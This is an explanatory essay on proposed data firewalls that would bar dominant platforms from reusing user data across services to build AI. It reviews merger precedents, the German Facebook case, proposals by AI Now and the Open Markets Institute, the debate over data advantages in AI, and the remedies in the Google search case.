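# Data Firewalls: Proposals to Bar Dominant Platforms from Reusing Their Data to Build AI

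## What a data firewall is, and its record before generative AI

A data firewall is a rule that stops one part of a company from using data that another part has collected. Some people call it a data silo, and competition lawyers long used the term "Chinese walls". Banks and law firms set up such walls voluntarily, for example to separate a team advising on a takeover from colleagues who could profit from knowing about it. Competition authorities have for years imposed them as a condition of approving mergers. In 2023 and 2024 two American policy organisations, the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, called for limits of this kind on dominant platforms, companies with lasting market power over a service that many users or businesses depend on. They wanted to prevent those companies from using data from their existing services to gain control of AI. Whether that is a good idea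 depends partly on whether firewalls work and partly on which kind is proposed, because the term covers rules of very different strength.

### A chatbot built from three services

A company that owns a search engine, a video site and an email service could use its data at four points in building and running a chatbot. In pretraining, the company trains a foundation model, a large model that it can later adapt to many products, on an enormous body of text, images and video, which could include video transcripts, search queries and emails. In fine-tuning, engineers train that model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, some of which could come from records of which search results people clicked. In retrieval, the software looks up information to answer a user's question. If someone asks what time their flight leaves, it finds the booking in their mailbox and gives it to the model, which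 reads it without any change to its internal parameters, or weights. In feedback from use, the company keeps the chatbot's conversations, sees which answers people accepted or corrected, and trains the next version on them.

The weakest firewall forbids the company to link one person's data across services. This no-linking rule severely restricts retrieval, since fetching someone's email into their chat links data from two services. It barely restricts pretraining, because the company can strip the account names from a billion emails and a billion search queries and put them in one training set without linking any two records that belong to the same person. A lawyer could still argue that this training set combines the two services' data, so the rule's effect on pretraining depends heavily on its wording.

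A consent rule forbids cross-use, the use of one service's data in a different service, unless the user agrees. Consent is easy to request and give for retrieval, because the user wants the result, such as a flight time from their email. It is harder to apply to pretraining. A consenting user's mailbox also contains messages from people who were never asked, and if the user later withdraws consent, the company can delete the emails but cannot readily remove their influence from the model's weights. If the company treats silence as agreement, most of the data will probably flow between services as before.

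A full ban on cross-use leaves the chatbot team with roughly the data an outsider could get: the public web, licensed material and the chatbot's own conversations. Its main drawback is that the chatbot can't retrieve information from a user's mailbox, even when the user asks it to. The ban also doesn't prevent a data feedback loop within the chatbot, where more users can still yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users.

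All of these rules also require someone to decide where one service ends and the next begins. If a company builds a chatbot into its search page and calls it a search feature, the search queries no longer pass from one service to another.

### Structural and behavioural remedies

Competition lawyers divide remedies into structural and behavioural ones. According to the OECD's *Remedies in Merger Cases* (2012), a structural remedy requires a company to divest an asset, while a behavioural remedy requires it to do something, or refrain from doing something, for a period after the deal. The OECD classes firewalls as behavioural. The most far-reaching structural remedy is structural separation, which bars one company from owning both lines of business. In the example, the company would have to sell the chatbot, spin it off or never build it.

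A firewall is classified this way because it doesn't change the owner's motive. The company still gains from anything the chatbot team learns by looking at the email. Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), emphasized this point in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), drawing on the observation by economists John Kwoka and Diana Moss that such remedies require a firm to act against its own profit. She also listed four drawbacks that the US Justice Department had set out in 2004: the cost of monitoring, the harm from evasion, the loss of conduct that would have helped competition, and a firm less able to adapt when its market changes.

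Sales disrupt the business and are hard to reverse, as the OECD notes, even though the danger they guard against may pass. They are also of little use in vertical mergers, those between a supplier and its customers, because the two companies have no overlapping business to sell. This is why firewalls are used mostly in vertical deals.

The families overlap more than their labels suggest. Khan's category of separations includes rules that let a company keep two businesses if it runs them through separate affiliates, and a strict enough firewall comes close to that. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, for instance, expects a company under a firewall to limit contact between staff and limit the sharing of premises, services and management, according to *Separation without a Breakup* (Guniganti, 2019), an essay by the then editor of *Global Competition Review*. Guniganti also points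 out that no firewall stops money from moving between the businesses. Profits from search can still pay for the chatbot's engineers and computers, and only a change of ownership would end that.

Even a firewall that nobody breaches has different effects from separating the businesses through a sale. Markovich, Shamir and Yehezkel (2024) modelled an online marketplace that also competes with a seller who knows its buyers better than the platform does. With no rule in place, the seller may hide what it knows for fear that the platform will target the same buyers. A firewall makes it safe for the seller to share the information, but the platform may then target the wrong buyers. Separation also removes the seller's reason for hiding the information, but it may create another problem because the seller can then use disclosure to keep a rival seller out. Neither remedy is simply a weaker version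 of the other, at least in this stylised setting.

### Firewalls in merger cases

Google's purchase of ITA in 2011 is the case closest to the later debate. ITA licensed a flight-search program called QPX to airlines and online travel agents, so the merger made Google a supplier to its own rivals in travel search. The Justice Department allowed the deal on condition that Google set up internal firewalls around those rivals' information, and a court approved the order. Khan writes that it is not publicly known whether the firewalls worked. A year after the order expired, Google shut down the interface through which it had offered QPX.

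The Justice Department had also used firewalls a few months earlier, when the cable company Comcast took control of NBC Universal. In a white paper for the American Antitrust Institute (2011), Moss and Kwoka described the two cases as part of a shift from limited conditions attached to other remedies towards complex restraints that need continuing supervision. They objected that firewalls impede the joint running of divisions that would otherwise work together. This objection is awkward for defenders of the remedy, because joint running is usually the benefit that justified the merger. The Justice Department had made the same point in its 2004 guidance, which called firewalls the exception.

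Enforcement can be slow, as another condition of the Comcast deal shows. Comcast had promised to place independent news channels fairly in its line-up. In June 2011 the broadcaster Bloomberg complained that it had not, and Khan recounts that the US communications regulator took more than two years to reach a final decision. Any viewer could see where Bloomberg's channel was placed, whereas a data leak between two departments would leave outsiders with much less evidence for a complaint.

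At the FTC, firewalls caused little argument until Staples, the office-supplies retailer, merged with Essendant, a wholesaler that also served Staples' competitors. In January 2019 the Commission cleared the merger on one condition, a firewall between Essendant's wholesale business and the Staples unit that sells to companies. Two of the five commissioners dissented. Rohit Chopra argued that the firewall would make misuse of the competitors' data less likely but not rule it out, and that nobody can police what employees say to one another. He would have considered making Essendant hand the data back to its customers. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter shared his doubts about the firewall. The majority replied that the FTC's earlier firewalls had been robust, and cited the agency's review of its own merger remedies, which rated every order in a vertical merger a success.

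That review is the nearest thing to systematic evidence. FTC staff examined all 89 merger orders the Commission issued between 2006 and 2012, and did case studies of 50 of them using interviews and seven years of sales data. The FTC (2017) announced that the remedies had protected or restored competition in the vast majority of cases, and that selling whole ongoing businesses had worked especially well. But only four of the 89 orders concerned vertical mergers, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard noted in *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies*.

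So "all vertical orders succeeded" means that four out of four did. The staff measured the state of competition afterwards. Interviews and sales figures can show that a market stayed healthy, but not that no information crossed the firewall or that anyone would have misused it without one. The study period includes the firewalls that the FTC imposed in 2010, with industry experts as monitors, when PepsiCo and Coca-Cola bought bottlers that also handled a rival's drinks, though bottling is very different from a business that depends on user data.

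European authorities have been much more sceptical, at least on paper. German law forbids the competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, from accepting merger commitments that it would have to monitor continuously, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Bundeskartellamt publishes merger remedies guidelines*. The authority's 2017 guidance rejects Chinese walls because, in Guniganti's summary, employees in almost any firm exchange information every day, which makes breaches extremely hard to spot. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a practitioners' guide, still lists such walls among the remedies that Germany does not generally consider effective. The European Commission told the OECD in 2011 that it had found firewalls "virtually impossible to monitor".

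The Commission has still accepted them, in 2017 when the chipmaker Broadcom bought Brocade, and in December 2020 when Google bought Fitbit, the maker of fitness trackers. Google promised to store the health and wellness data of European Fitbit users separately, not to use it for advertising, and to let users decide whether its other services, such as search and maps, could have it. In the terms of the chatbot example, Google accepted a full ban for one purpose and a consent rule for the rest. The commitments run for ten years, and the Commission can extend the one on advertising for up to ten more. An outside trustee checks compliance.

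The Fitbit silo also serves a different purpose from the earlier firewalls. Those in Google/ITA and Staples/Essendant protected rivals' confidential information, which a manager could exploit after seeing it once. The Fitbit silo guards against the advantage that comes from a large volume of users' own data, and the AI proposals address the same concern.

### The German Facebook case

The most ambitious attempt at a data firewall came from the Bundeskartellamt, the same German authority that refuses such firewalls in merger cases. On 6 February 2019 it prohibited Facebook from requiring users of its social network to let it collect data about them elsewhere and attach that data to their Facebook accounts. This covered data from Facebook's other services, such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and from the millions of outside websites and apps that carried its "Like" button or its analytics tools.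 By the authority's count, Facebook had more than 95% of the daily users of social networks in Germany, so users who disliked the terms had no alternative. The authority's legal theory was that Facebook had exploited its dominance by imposing unfair terms, and it used data protection law to judge whether the terms were fair.

The order let each service keep collecting its own data. Facebook could combine that data with a Facebook account only with voluntary consent, and it could not exclude people who refused. In the Bundeskartellamt's (2019) announcement, its president, Andreas Mundt, called this an "internal divestiture" of Facebook's data. Guniganti reports that elsewhere he described the remedy as not exactly structural but going in a "structural direction".

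The term "divestiture" overstates what the order did, because after a divestiture the seller no longer has the asset. Facebook kept all its services and all their data, and could still combine a user's data across them if the user agreed. The order also did not cover data that Facebook collected on Facebook itself. A background paper from the Bundeskartellamt (2019) accepted that a social network funded by advertising has to process personal data and that users expect this. The order was a consent rule, backed by possible fines of up to 10% of annual turnover.

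The case took more than five years to settle. Facebook appealed, and in August 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf suspended the order. The Federal Court of Justice lifted the suspension in June 2020. In March 2021 the Düsseldorf court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, including whether a competition authority may interpret data protection law. The Court of Justice ruled in July 2023 that it may. Meanwhile, the authority and the company, by then called Meta, were negotiating.

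The Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) describes the resulting controls for users. An Accounts Centre lets people choose which Meta services to connect, and a "cookie" setting lets them keep data from outside websites and apps separate from their Facebook data. Meta also agreed to show prominent notices to users who had consented in the past. By design, Meta still combines data for security purposes for a limited time, whatever a user chooses. In October 2024 Meta withdrew its appeal, the order became final, and the authority closed the case.

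Mundt called the decision groundbreaking, and legally it was. It helped to inspire the EU's Digital Markets Act, which now requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining data across services. The decision is weaker as evidence that firewalls work. The Bundeskartellamt judged Meta's measures sufficient to close the case, but said this did not mean all competition concerns had gone. It also left open whether Meta complied with the Digital Markets Act and data protection law, which other authorities enforce. It published no figures with the announcement on how many users had chosen to keep their data separate, and no evidence that a rival network had gained as a result.

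### Khan's objection and the reply

Khan's article, written around the time of the German order, contains the argument that advocates of firewalls most need to answer. She argues that regulating how information spreads inside a firm is difficult in any market. It is harder in markets "built around the intricate collection, combination, and sale of data", because the firm knows far more about its own systems than any enforcer does and has more to gain from a breach, since it makes its money by combining data. Antitrust agencies, which mostly bring cases and do not supervise industries, are badly placed to monitor compliance. She concludes that the less an enforcer can see, the more sense it makes to change the firm's incentives by separating the businesses. Schinkel and van Oosten (2025), in *Breaking up Big Tech*, reach a similar view of behavioural remedies against platforms. They expect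 such remedies to need constant policing and to invite "creative compliance". They would separate the parts of a platform that rank and recommend things from the businesses that profit from the ranking.

Guniganti first replies that neither Khan nor Moss could name a firewall that had clearly failed. That was fair in July 2019, but it proves little, because secrecy hides failures as well as successes. A plausible failure surfaced soon afterwards. Amazon had said publicly that it did not use individual sellers' data to launch its own products, but declined to tell Guniganti whether a formal firewall enforced this. In April 2020 the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Schinkel and van Oosten cite, reported that Amazon had used its sellers' data for that purpose. Amazon's wall was a company policy with no outside monitor, so the episode is better evidence about self-restraint than about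 a supervised order.

The stronger part of the reply is that transfers of bulk data are easier to monitor than conversation. Chopra's worry about Staples was conversation, and a sales team can do the damage in a few minutes. A platform's advantage comes from bulk data, which moves through machines that can log it. Moss thought it unlikely that a government order would put a human monitor inside a company. Guniganti suggests that software on employees' computers and email systems might instead detect flows between units that should be separate. Similarly, the Bundeskartellamt thought it could make random checks by recording the signals that websites send to Facebook.

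This seems right up to a point, since employees cannot pass on a billion emails by word of mouth. But the German method relies on traffic between a website and Facebook, which outsiders can observe. Data moves from WhatsApp's servers to Facebook's inside the company, so an authority would depend on logs that the company itself keeps, or on a trustee with access to them, as in the Fitbit case. In the chatbot example, the emails need not move at all. The email team could train a model on them on its side of the firewall and give the chatbot team only the finished weights. A log of user records would not show this transfer, so a firewall meant for AI would have to cover the models trained on the data as well as the data.

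## The proposals of AI Now and the Open Markets Institute, 2023 and 2024

The AI Now Institute studies the power of the companies that build AI. The Open Markets Institute is an anti-monopoly group based in Washington and Brussels. Between April 2023 and October 2024, they made several separate recommendations about platform data, but neither drafted a single rule called a data firewall. Some of these recommendations would restrict how a company reuses its data, while others would open the data to outsiders. The two groups also made many recommendations on cloud computing, mergers and copyright.

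### What the two groups asked for

"Toxic Competition", a chapter of the AI Now Institute's *2023 Landscape Report* (2023), called for bright-line rules to restrict the collection of first-party data for advertising. Such rules are flat prohibitions that apply without proof of harm in each case. First-party data is what a company gathers on its own services, as Google does from searches. Most privacy laws and bills of the time targeted third-party data, which companies gather through trackers on other people's websites. The chapter makes no proposal about training AI models, though a company that collected less data for advertising would also have less to train on later.

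Proposed rules for AI followed in August 2023, when the campaign group Accountable Tech published the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* with AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The three groups wanted to prohibit "most secondary uses" of personal data, meaning uses other than the one for which a person handed it over. The detailed rule under that heading is narrower. It applies data minimisation to sensitive data, which a company could collect or process only where "strictly necessary" to provide or maintain a product the person had requested. The groups took their definition of sensitive data, which includes private messages such as emails, from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan 2022 bill that never passed.

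This rule would have nearly the opposite effect of a no-linking rule on the chatbot built from search, video and email. It would probably allow retrieval, because a user who asks when their flight leaves has requested a service that needs the email. It would probably forbid pretraining on the same mailbox, since an email service works without it. However, the company could still call the chatbot a feature of the email service, and the training a way of maintaining it.

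The framework would also bar platform owners from using "non-public data from business users to unfairly compete with them", as the *Wall Street Journal* had reported Amazon doing to its sellers. Because the ban covers only unfair competition, a platform that trained a general-purpose model on thousands of sellers' records could argue that it was not competing unfairly with any of them.

The framework's most drastic measure would bar dominant cloud providers from owning, or having a financial interest in, large-scale commercial AI. Accountable Tech and its partners named Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and cited earlier American separations in railways, banking and telecommunications. This structural separation is based on computing power rather than data. Google would have to give up its AI business, which would make a firewall between that business and its search engine largely unnecessary.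 Meta holds vast amounts of user data but is not one of the three cloud companies, so it could keep its AI division, subject only to the data rules. The data rules therefore complement the separation by covering companies it leaves out.

Amba Kak, who leads AI Now, argued for data minimisation in testimony before a House subcommittee in October 2023 and the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024.

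The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest*, published in November 2023, proposed taking cloud computing away from the largest platforms and regulating it as a public utility. It also proposed that governments recognise the data large platforms collect as essential services as "public in nature" and regulate access to it. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024), published that October with the Mozilla Foundation's support, set out a competition policy for AI. It suggested separating cloud computing from the rest of the big technology companies, AI models from operating systems, and chips from cloud computing. It did not suggest separating AI models from the search engines or social networks that supply their data.

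The word "firewall" appears in neither "Toxic Competition" nor the Zero Trust framework, and von Thun and Hanley do not use it for any of their remedies. The closest equivalents in these texts are the limit on secondary uses and the ban on exploiting business users' data, both from the Zero Trust framework, which AI Now co-wrote.

### The case for acting on data

The antitrust argument starts by treating data as an input to AI. Von Thun and Hanley accept that much of the core training data for large models is public, but point out that collecting and cleaning it takes money and skilled staff. They think proprietary data helps most in fine-tuning, and expect it to matter more once companies have finished scraping the public web. In their view, the data a company has gathered through social media, search and cloud services gives it a "decisive competitive advantage" over companies limited to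 public data.

Courtney Radsch, who directs Open Markets' Center for Journalism and Liberty, went further the same month in *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before it's Too Late*. The paper called data the defining characteristic of generative AI, arguing that computing power and talent also matter in many other industries. That is a reason to study data closely, but it doesn't show that data is scarcer than computing power or talent.

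Von Thun and Hanley offer little evidence for this advantage. They state that large companies were already gaining from proprietary data in this way, but they cite only a magazine article about personal information in AI training. A company may well train on such data without ending up with a better model than its rivals.

Another concern is leverage, the use of strength in one market to gain ground in another. The AI Now Institute cites Facebook's 2013 purchase of Onavo, whose app routed users' internet traffic through Onavo's network. This let Facebook see how widely people were using rival services, and what it learned played a significant part in its decision to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion the following year. Von Thun and Hanley say a company that sells cloud computing or runs an app store could similarly fine-tune its own AI models on its business customers' data, or copy the most popular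 AI apps. They present this as a danger, not an established practice, and cite earlier accusations that Amazon and Apple copied products sold through their stores.

Onavo is a good example of harm from cross-use, but it is weak evidence that firewalls would prevent such harm. The valuable information was that WhatsApp was growing fast, and a manager could pass that on in one sentence without it appearing in any log of data transfers.

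A data feedback loop may prolong a chatbot's lead once it is on the market. Von Thun and Hanley point out that people's questions and reactions give the company material for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They conclude that newcomers will find it exceptionally difficult to challenge the leaders.

If they are right, a firewall would have to take effect before the platform uses search or email data to attract the chatbot's first users, because even a full ban on cross-use would not stop this loop once it has started. After that, requiring the platform to share data, or to let users take their data to a rival, would do more than a firewall.

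### Why AI Now would limit data instead of sharing it

AI Now's most distinctive claim is that privacy law and competition law undermine each other when authorities apply them separately. Its main example is Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to end the Chrome browser's support for third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow a person from one website to another. Removing them seemed to improve privacy, but publishers complained that they would lose advertising revenue while Google, with its enormous store of first-party data, would become stronger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021.

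The AI Now Institute rejects a conventional competition remedy, making Google share its data with the publishers, because it would restore competition by letting more companies exploit the same people. It draws on the legal scholar Maurice Stucke, who describes companies in digital advertising as competing "about us, not for us," trying to outdo one another at profiling and manipulating users. More rivals in such a market could mean more surveillance. AI Now would therefore restrict data collection itself, so that no company could profit from it, whatever its market position.

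This is a strong argument for a privacy rule. It is weaker as competition policy, because taking an advantage away from Google gives a rival nothing to build with. A rule that binds everyone would also stop a small company from using its customers' data in a second product, even though it has no dominance to abuse. AI Now's approach helps competition only if the largest platforms depend on the restricted data much more than their challengers do. That seems plausible in targeted advertising but is less obvious in AI, where companies can train on the public web and licensed material.

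A limit on future cross-use would let companies keep the models they have already trained on this data. Accountable Tech and its partners praise the FTC for forcing companies to delete algorithms built on "ill-gotten data". Deletion orders would cover finished weights, but the agency can issue one only once it has a case that the company broke the law.

### Platform data as a public resource

The Open Markets Institute described platform data as "public in nature," a view that supports almost the opposite of a firewall. The access regime it wanted would presumably release at least some of the data to people or companies that could show a public interest in using it.

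A regulator could reconcile a firewall with a sharing rule by denying a platform's AI division access to the platform's data except on the terms available to outsiders. The division would then have to apply for search records like any other developer. AI Now's objection would apply, because more companies would hold records of what people search for and write. The strength of that objection would depend largely on whether the regulator released individual records or only statistics drawn from them.

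Von Thun and Hanley still favoured wider access to data in 2024. They suggested that authorities with the power to investigate whole markets, such as the CMA, could require dominant companies to share data without first proving that anyone had broken the law. For the United States, they drew on common carriage, the doctrine that obliges railways and telephone companies to serve all customers on fair terms. They argued that applying it to the technology giants would cancel deals that give favoured partners exclusive or preferential access to data. They cited privacy as a concern about the data feedback loop, but did not explain how compulsory sharing would avoid the harm AI Now feared it would cause.

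### Distrust of internal walls

Both groups doubted the kind of wall that "firewall" usually means. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Google, which bought DoubleClick, an advertising technology company, for $3.1 billion. At the time, Google stressed that its privacy policies prohibited it from combining its own data with data from other websites, but in 2016 it quietly dropped the restriction. AI Now argues that by then Google had less reason to fear that users would leave. Like Amazon's policy on seller data, the restriction was voluntary, and its removal suggests that a dominant platform will keep such a promise only while doing so requires little sacrifice.

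In February 2022, Google made legally binding commitments to the CMA to end the Privacy Sandbox investigation. They included "data silos" intended to prevent Google from having better access to data than its competitors, an internal monitoring committee and an outside trustee. AI Now thought the silos were arguably the strongest of these commitments but did not trust them. It argued that they left the regulator to uncover any breach, and that the public would have to either "take Google's word for it" or pay for expensive and untested inspection tools.

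The silos were never properly tested because they were meant for a Chrome without third-party cookies, and Google abandoned its plan to remove those cookies in July 2024. In April 2025 it confirmed that it would not introduce a separate prompt asking users whether to allow them. The CMA released Google from the commitments that October because they were no longer needed.

Open Markets reached a similar view from merger cases. Von Thun and Hanley cite Google's purchase of Fitbit as a merger in which the authorities accepted behavioural remedies. They list promises to keep pools of data apart among the remedies that authorities struggle to design, monitor and update, and they prefer making companies sell businesses or blocking the merger. They also note that the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013 for breaking a promise to show Windows users a choice of browsers, even though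 anyone with a Windows computer could check whether it was kept.

Groups that doubt internal walls this much need to explain why their own data rules would work better. AI Now contrasts Google's silos with "structural separation or bright-line rules", but the two solve different problems. If Google sold its AI business, it would have no AI division to secretly pass emails to. A bright-line rule settles in advance whether using the emails is illegal, so the authority doesn't have to argue about harm, but someone still has to find out whether the engineers used them. Khan's objection, that enforcers see far less of a platform's systems than the platform does, applies to a flat ban almost as much as to a negotiated one.

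The Zero Trust framework from Accountable Tech and its partners partly addresses this. It would require companies to document their compliance throughout development and give independent auditors full access to the systems and data. That is considerably stronger oversight than an internal committee at Google would provide. But it is still monitoring, and the same groups warn that rules based mainly on audits tend to strengthen the industry's leaders in practice.

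### The closest American bill

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act came closer to these proposals than any other US bill on platforms. David Cicilline and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in 2021, and Klobuchar reintroduced it in the Senate in 2023. Its main purpose was to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products, but it would also have barred them from using non-public data generated by their business users' activity to offer products that competed with those users' own. The ban in the Zero Trust framework closely resembles this rule.

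The bill's data rule concerned business users, so it would have protected a merchant on Amazon but would not in general have prevented Google from training a chatbot on people's searches and emails. Congress never passed the bill. Von Thun and Hanley thought it was the only antitrust bill then before Congress that could offer some protection against the harms they described, and suggested first redesigning it for AI. They discussed its rules on favouritism, using the example of Google promoting its Gemini chatbot on Android phones, but not its data rule.

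### What the groups have asked for since

The Open Markets Institute came closest to describing a firewall in March 2025, after the main proposals. Its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), addressed to the White House's science office, mentioned "restrictions on how data can be leveraged across different business lines" as a possible remedy for companies already found to have behaved as monopolists, not as a general rule. Open Markets ranked these restrictions below separation, writing that remedies "should" include selling off parts of a corporation and "could" include the data restrictions. It also called for deleting both the data and the resulting algorithms in some cases where companies secretly loosened their privacy terms to train AI.

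AI Now has kept the broader programme but given data rules less prominence. Its 2025 *A Roadmap for Action* still lists a "zero-trust" policy agenda among its strategies. AI Now's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* has three parts: structural separation, closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships, and bright-line rules. The examples of bright-line rules are bans on self-preferencing and discrimination, and none concerns moving data between services. The structural separations would keep cloud companies out of the market for AI models, or technology companies out of energy supply.

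The Open Markets Institute, too, has shifted its attention towards computing power and access. Its 2026 reports include two on cloud computing in Europe, one on whose interests AI agents serve, and one on the market for news and creative content used in AI. Its programme, *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, relies on non-discrimination, transparency, liability and interoperability, and does not propose a data firewall. Radsch has continued to work on data monopolies, and concludes in *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) that existing competition approaches are of limited use in preventing them or breaking them up.

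## Whether platform data gives an advantage in AI: critics, replies and evidence

A firewall can help competition in AI only if the data behind it matters for building AI. Von Thun and Hanley wrote that it does but offered little evidence, and several critics think the evidence suggests it doesn't.

### The firms with the most data did not lead

*From Data Myths to Data Reality* (Manne and Auer, 2024), an article for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues that if user data were decisive, Google and Meta should have been far ahead when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Both had worked on AI for about a decade, and Meta arguably had the world's largest collection of real chats. Yet in April 2023 ChatGPT drew 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, Bard. In image generation, too, the most visited services were Midjourney, Stable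 Diffusion and OpenAI's Dall-E, although Google and Meta held enormous stores of pictures and video.

Some critics argue that data has diminishing returns. Once a company has enough, more of it adds little, while a better training method or more careful data selection may add a lot. They quote the economist Catherine Tucker, who reviewed the research and found little evidence of economies of scale or scope in digital data. They also think the most useful data is usually specific to the task, and that good design can make up for having little of it. Uber had no customer records when it took on taxi companies that did, and Google overtook Yahoo despite starting with far fewer users.

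This is good evidence that a company can lead in AI without a large store of user data, but much weaker evidence that such a store is useless. Manne and Auer do not show that Google and Meta had trained their early chatbots on private messages or search records. If the companies hadn't, the chatbots' slow start is not evidence of what that data was worth. Manne and Auer also acknowledged that the market was still changing, and that the platforms' existing services could become an advantage once AI companies had to deal with revenue and scale.

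Critics also argue that a company that uses data to improve its product is competing, so calling the data a barrier to entry comes close to calling competition itself a barrier. This objection works against a general complaint about big datasets, but less well against the complaint about cross-use by a dominant platform, which is that the company gathered the data from people who had little choice.

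Abbott and Marar argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (Mercatus Center, 2025; republished in a law journal in 2026) that outsiders can find substitutes for platform data. Developers scrape the web, download open datasets, buy licences and deal with data brokers. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. They also think that having the right data matters more than having more data. In their hypothetical example, a facial recognition system for a large American city would do better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million of one sex or race.

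When real data is scarce, developers can generate synthetic data. Abbott and Marar cite an MIT project in which models trained on synthetic images outperformed others trained on real images. They accept that synthetic data copies the flaws of the sample it imitates and can't fully replace real data, and that a model may deteriorate if developers rely on synthetic data too heavily.

Most of this is persuasive as an account of pretraining, but some of the examples are shaky. Abbott and Marar say that xAI's Grok was trained entirely on public web data, but a source they cite suggests that Grok 3 also learned from X, a social network in the same group. According to Radsch, X has restricted other developers' use of its posts. Abbott and Marar also say that anyone can scrape public posts on Facebook and Instagram, but Radsch sees a trend towards platforms forbidding scraping.

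### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

Whether extra data entrenches a company depends partly on which customers benefit from it. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) presents a theoretical model of competition with two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, a company pools its customers' data to improve the product for all of them, as when a search engine ranks results by what most people click. In within-user learning, it uses data from one customer's repeated use to improve the product for that customer, as when an email program suggests the people she writes to every Monday. The size of the advantage depends, among other things, on how quickly more data stops helping and how much data each firm already has.

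According to an article published by the IMF (2025), Google trained its spellchecker some 20 years ago on the typos in billions of searches, and no competitor had anything similar. The article predicts that AI will widen the gap between companies that have such data and companies that don't. But such a lead can end. Even chatbots whose developers never saw Google's search records now correct spelling well.

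In Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021), Hagiu and Wright themselves warned against equating this kind of learning with ordinary network effects. A new member typically makes even a large social network more useful to its existing members, but one more customer's data may barely improve a mature product.

The advantage from learning about an individual user fades less easily. Such learning does little to attract new customers, but it gives existing ones a reason to stay, because a rival initially knows nothing about them, however many other customers it has. A company that learns in both ways is in the strongest position, and Radsch agrees that combining the two makes dominance more likely. Radsch also cites Hagiu and Wright's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025) on the continuing dispute over whether data advantages last, particularly where people use several services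 at once or extra data has diminishing returns.

A new chatbot normally takes months of conversation to accumulate much information about a customer. With cross-use, it can draw on that customer's old mail and searches, so it already has a great deal of it on the first day.

### Radsch's reply: control over other people's access

Radsch replies that the critics treat data as a single input and ask whether rivals can get enough of it. Radsch divides data into four kinds: what a company gathers from its own users and operations, what it licenses from others, what it takes from the open web, and what its models generate. Radsch uses the term "layered data power" for the strength a company gains by combining these kinds of data and setting the terms on which others can access them.

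Google, for example, trains AI on YouTube videos but has told other companies that doing so breaks YouTube's terms of service. After licensing its posts to Google, Reddit blocked other search engines from indexing its site. Publishers who want to keep their articles out of Google's AI features risk losing visibility in its search results, which they depend on. Radsch also doubts that synthetic data removes the platforms' advantage, because generating good data takes a good model, and developers have so far needed a great deal of real data to build one.

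This usefully corrects the idea that public data is equally available to everyone, but it is less convincing as proof of a lasting advantage. Radsch concedes that exclusive licences between content owners and AI developers are extraordinarily rare, and that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while they remain so. The paper also doesn't measure how much any of the four kinds improves a model. A firewall would address only part of the problem, too. A full ban on cross-use would give Google's chatbot team the same access to YouTube as outsiders, but it wouldn't affect the Reddit licence.

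### What the Google search case revealed

The US government's case over Google's search monopoly gave outsiders an unusual view of how a platform handles such data. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law through exclusive agreements with browser developers, phone makers and carriers. Among other effects, the agreements denied rivals the volume of searches they needed to improve. The remedies hearing, in April and May 2025, dealt at length with AI.

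Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, testified that the control letting publishers opt out of AI training covers DeepMind's work. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025) reported that once Google's search division has the Gemini model, the division can train it further on content from publishers who had opted out, for products such as AI Overviews, the generated summaries in search results.

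A government lawyer showed Collins an internal document from August 2024 indicating that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models learn from, because publishers had opted out. The document also listed "sessions data" from search, according to Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt out*.

These numbers support only limited conclusions. Half is a large share, but Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, and 160 billion would be about 1% of a training set that size. The 80 billion tokens were also publishers' content rather than users' emails or searches. The document lists sessions data, but that does not establish that Google trained Gemini on it or that Gemini improved as a result.

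The testimony is more useful as evidence about internal walls. No one had to breach this one, because DeepMind could respect every opt-out and the model could then move to a division that was free to ignore them. A firewall would therefore have to bind every division that trains the model further, as well as the one that built it.

Gemini also benefits from search in ways that don't involve training. Google uses an internal tool called FastSearch to retrieve web results and ground Gemini's answers in them. According to *US Court's Remedies Not Enough*, published by Tech Policy Press, the court's discussion of FastSearch suggests that a smaller set of high-quality websites is enough for grounding answers. If so, a rival may not need an index as large as Google's.

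### Sharing the data instead of walling it off

In his remedies decision of 2 September 2025 in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Judge Mehta wrote that the proceedings had been as much about keeping Google's dominance from carrying over into generative AI as about competition in search. He barred exclusive distribution deals for the Gemini app as well as for search. Google must also give "Qualified Competitors" some of its search index and some data on how users interact with results, but no advertising data. It must supply those competitors with search results and text ads, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own technology. Mehta refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser. The court issued its detailed order on 5 December.

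The plaintiffs had not proposed a firewall, so Mehta did not choose data sharing over one. None of the many behavioural remedies they requested would have stopped Google from using its own search records to improve Gemini. The closest was a right for publishers to keep their content out of Google's AI training. Mehta rejected it as unrelated to Google's unlawful acts and too much like regulation.

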